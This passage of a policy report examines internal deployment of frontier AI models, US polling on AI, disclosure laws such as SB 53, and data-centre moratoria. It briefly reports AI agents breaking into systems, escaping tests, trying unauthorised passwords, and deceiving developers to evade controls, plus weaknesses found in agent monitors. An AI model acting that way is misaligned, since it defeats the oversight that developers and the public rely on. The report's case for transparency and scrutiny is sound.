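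*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 per cent expected a public release. One suggested that a lab might train a large model, never sell it, and use it to produce cheaper models for customers. Those customers would have no way to tell how much better the original was. Other interviewees thought word of such models would get out anyway through commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting.

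Internal use is hard to see from outside because only employees use an internal model, and they usually owe their company confidentiality, whereas a released model has millions of users who find its faults and complain about them in public. Labs also tend to publish test results when they release a model, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether they assess internal models in the same way. Anthropic did so at least once, as its report on Mythos Preview includes an alignment assessment from before internal deployment. Yet an internal model may be able to do more damage than a public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a company can give it access to sensitive data and infrastructure that no customer's model would reach, and can use it to help design its successor.

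Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes closing the gap by adding a condition to Amodei's waiting period. A lab could not use a new model to help build the next one until the new model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then get to know every model before a lab used it to help build another.

A model like Mythos Preview, which could write working cyberattacks, is an obvious problem for the rule because a lab eager to start the 90 days might release it too soon. But the rule would let the lab keep the model private as long as the lab didn't use it to build a successor, and a company that thinks a model is too dangerous for customers should at least hesitate before using it to build the next one. The rule would work better for models that are dangerous because they behave unpredictably than for models that criminals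 would want to use.

### What people believe AI can do

More than a billion people use AI, and the news covers it constantly, so few people can have missed it entirely. The public's fears also match recent events fairly well. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, something OpenAI's agents had done that summer. Sixty-five per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

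However, only 34 per cent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. It already does that for many users, so people may underrate its benefits as well as its dangers. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally.

Todd counted the general public among the groups that had most underestimated AI progress. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted that March, a slight majority of respondents likewise said AI had developed faster than they expected. This is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast, because people may not remember what they used to expect.

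International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of respondents to a CNN poll were more "fearful" than excited about AI, and in the next paragraph that they were more "concerned". Concern can be milder than fear, so headlines about these polls need some care.

### Who people think should decide

American polls have found majorities for more control over AI regardless of how the pollster asked. In 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about a pause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation in early 2026, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did so that autumn. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll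 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll but does not give its sample, dates or exact questions.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger? | 67 per cent in favour, 16 per cent against |
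| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February and March 2026; adults | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | Too little 65 per cent, about right 26, too much 8 |
| Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64 per cent, about right 27, too slow 8 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026; Americans | More or less regulation of AI? | More 66 per cent, less 12 |
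| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin | 2026; not given | Immediate federal regulation? A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place? | 57 per cent for regulation, 63 per cent for a pause |

Both questions about a pause made it easy to say yes. Verasight's question told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea. The Journal's, as Austin describes it, combined AI development with data centres, so people who feared extinction and people who feared higher electricity bills could give the same answer. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, observes that pollsters have rarely measured people's preferences against the tradeoffs. One exception is a Quinnipiac question that Austin cites, in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That answer is more informative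 because the question mentions a tradeoff.

People also have views about who should be in charge. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for an organisation that Alex Bores, the New York legislator, had just launched. Voters in both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, which is unsurprising given the alternative. Fox News offered voters a harder choice. According to its report *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent called big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 per cent said the opposite. In 2019, 58 per cent had chosen big government and 35 per cent big technology companies.

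None of these polls tested whether people know who controls the labs. Someone can want the public to decide without having heard of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. It probably matters more that voters know which officials to blame, and the government has made that difficult by keeping secret its framework for testing models.

Voters who do want change have trouble voting for it. AI came last of 13 issues in Gold's poll. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)). A politician who reads these polls may reasonably conclude that ignoring AI will lose few votes.

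### What labs have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires labs to publish similar safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, and publish a summary if that would help others deal with serious risks.

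The public learns little from these rules about how labs use their own models internally. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The EU code asks labs to describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither text specifies what information about internal deployment a lab should disclose or make public. A lab could therefore comply with either a page of generalities or a full account.

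Charnock and colleagues suggest a fuller account, in which a lab would disclose how much of its computing for running models goes to internal ones, how long those models work without a person steering them, and what share of their changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The lab would also say which uses it forbids and whether it has tested its monitors by trying to fool them. Some of this could help competitors or attackers, so the public would get a summary, and auditors and regulators would get the details. News that one lab was shifting its compute to internal research could also push its rivals to do the same.

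Outsiders with access to a lab's systems can find faults in them. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Ordinary readers could not have found these from a published summary, however detailed. For internal deployment, the public mostly needs to know that someone competent and independent has examined the systems, and whether the lab fixed what that person found.

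Reporting deadlines help less than they seem to, because they start only when a lab discovers an incident and recognises that the law covers it. Most of California's categories of critical incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. To be reportable, a break-in that hurt nobody would have to fall under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incidents that became public in 2026 did so after delays of between a few days, for the break-in that Hugging Face itself announced, and 11 months, for the oldest case OpenAI disclosed in September. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* concludes that the companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

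Employees can shorten these delays if they feel safe to speak. SB 53 bars large labs from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell employees who use it each month what they are doing about the report. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and in some circumstances it also protects people who go public.

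The engineer in the invented release shows how narrow the Californian protection is. She would belong to the protected group because her job is testing models. But her result, like most early warnings, is far from proof of a catastrophe. The model tried unauthorised passwords in 4 runs out of 20, and she could hardly be sure that the law covered a complaint about that. This provision also would not protect her if she took her result to a newspaper.

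### The fight over data centres

The public has influenced AI development most clearly by opposing data centres. In March 2025, 65 per cent of American voters supported building them across the country and 14 per cent opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. By April 2026, about 36 per cent supported it and 53 per cent opposed it.

Politicians responded quickly. On 4 June New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a pause of her own. King (2026) reports in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that she wanted time to write rules to protect the environment and people's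 utility bills. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused permits until an audit had assessed data centres' effect on the state's power grid and water supply.

New York gave up little at first because it had almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But by May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid (Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*). That is enough electricity for about 240 sites of 50 megawatts, the smallest size the order covers. Texas matters more because it already has some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

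Poll results on local AI data centres vary with who asks and how. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reported for Gallup in May that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. In July, Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI labs, found that 38 per cent of respondents would support one near their home and 34 per cent would oppose it, according to Axios (2026). Even in that poll, nearly half of respondents wanted a temporary ban on construction, while 16 per cent opposed it.

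Axios describes data centres as a stand-in for broader anger about AI. This makes sense, because a resident who fears that AI will take her job can't vote on a training run but can attend a public hearing about a substation. But pausing permits is a crude response. It raises the cost of compute for careful and careless labs alike, and doesn't affect how they use the data centres they already have. The rules that New York writes during its year-long pause will concern electricity and water, and a lab could satisfy all of them while running a dangerous model.

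### When companies changed their minds

Pressure has also changed decisions inside the labs. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. Charities, former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware took an interest. In May 2025 the company announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Without that reversal, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, might not have the right to appoint the company's directors.

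In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The publicity led OpenAI to begin releasing former staff from the agreements within a week.

Pressure from customers and lawsuits has had some success too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the old model complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls a week later, although it had already been planning some changes.

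In most of these cases, somebody could hurt OpenAI if it refused. The attorneys general had legal power over the non-profit, subscribers could cancel, and a court could award damages. The former employees had only publicity, but OpenAI needed to keep hiring people like them. Nobody outside a lab has comparable leverage over an internal training run, partly because outsiders usually don't know about it. On 21 November 2026, people marched through central London to call for better AI safety, but they had nothing to withhold from labs that refused to slow down.

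Elections have produced less so far. Bores ran for Congress in New York, became a leading target of the AI industry, and lost. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that data centres had taken a prominent role in major midterm races, which again gave voters more say over data centres than over the models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle drawn from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules it uses to train Claude. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed parts of its guidelines.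 Neither exercise asked whether the company should build a more powerful model.

Daly notes that OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes. Daly suggests that before a public agency signs an AI contract, it should give the people affected time to question the terms, then explain which of their concerns changed the agreement. The labs could do the same in their own consultations. People will soon stop taking part in consultations that change nothing, even if those consultations are honest.

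### Noticing without being able to stop

Kulveit, Hadshar and others fear that people could lose influence gradually, through many small steps that nobody thinks worth resisting. The events of 2026 count against the idea that nobody would notice. Public support for data centres collapsed in just over a year, governors of both parties acted, and two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation. A majority already fear the change these writers describe. In October, 62 per cent told ABC News pollsters they saw a high risk that people would become unable to make decisions without AI's help.

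But people have reacted unevenly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. Their broader views of AI stayed stable over the same months, despite OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. Gallup did find that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Still, proposed local data centres seem to have affected public opinion more than agents escaping a test did.

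Hadshar sees a risk in AI advisers that favour their makers, but it looks limited for now. In September, 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and only 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for (Labow). The risk will grow if more people rely on AI for political news.

One version of the gradual argument holds even if everyone is aware. A worker may think AI is bad for society and still use it every day, because giving it up alone would put her behind her colleagues and change nothing else. She is in much the same position as a lab that would like everyone to slow down but won't do so by itself. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, and many of them must also belong to the 57 per cent who say it is bad for society, or know people who do. Buck warns that if research speeds up and labs release less, the public may have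 its say only after the decisions have become irreversible.
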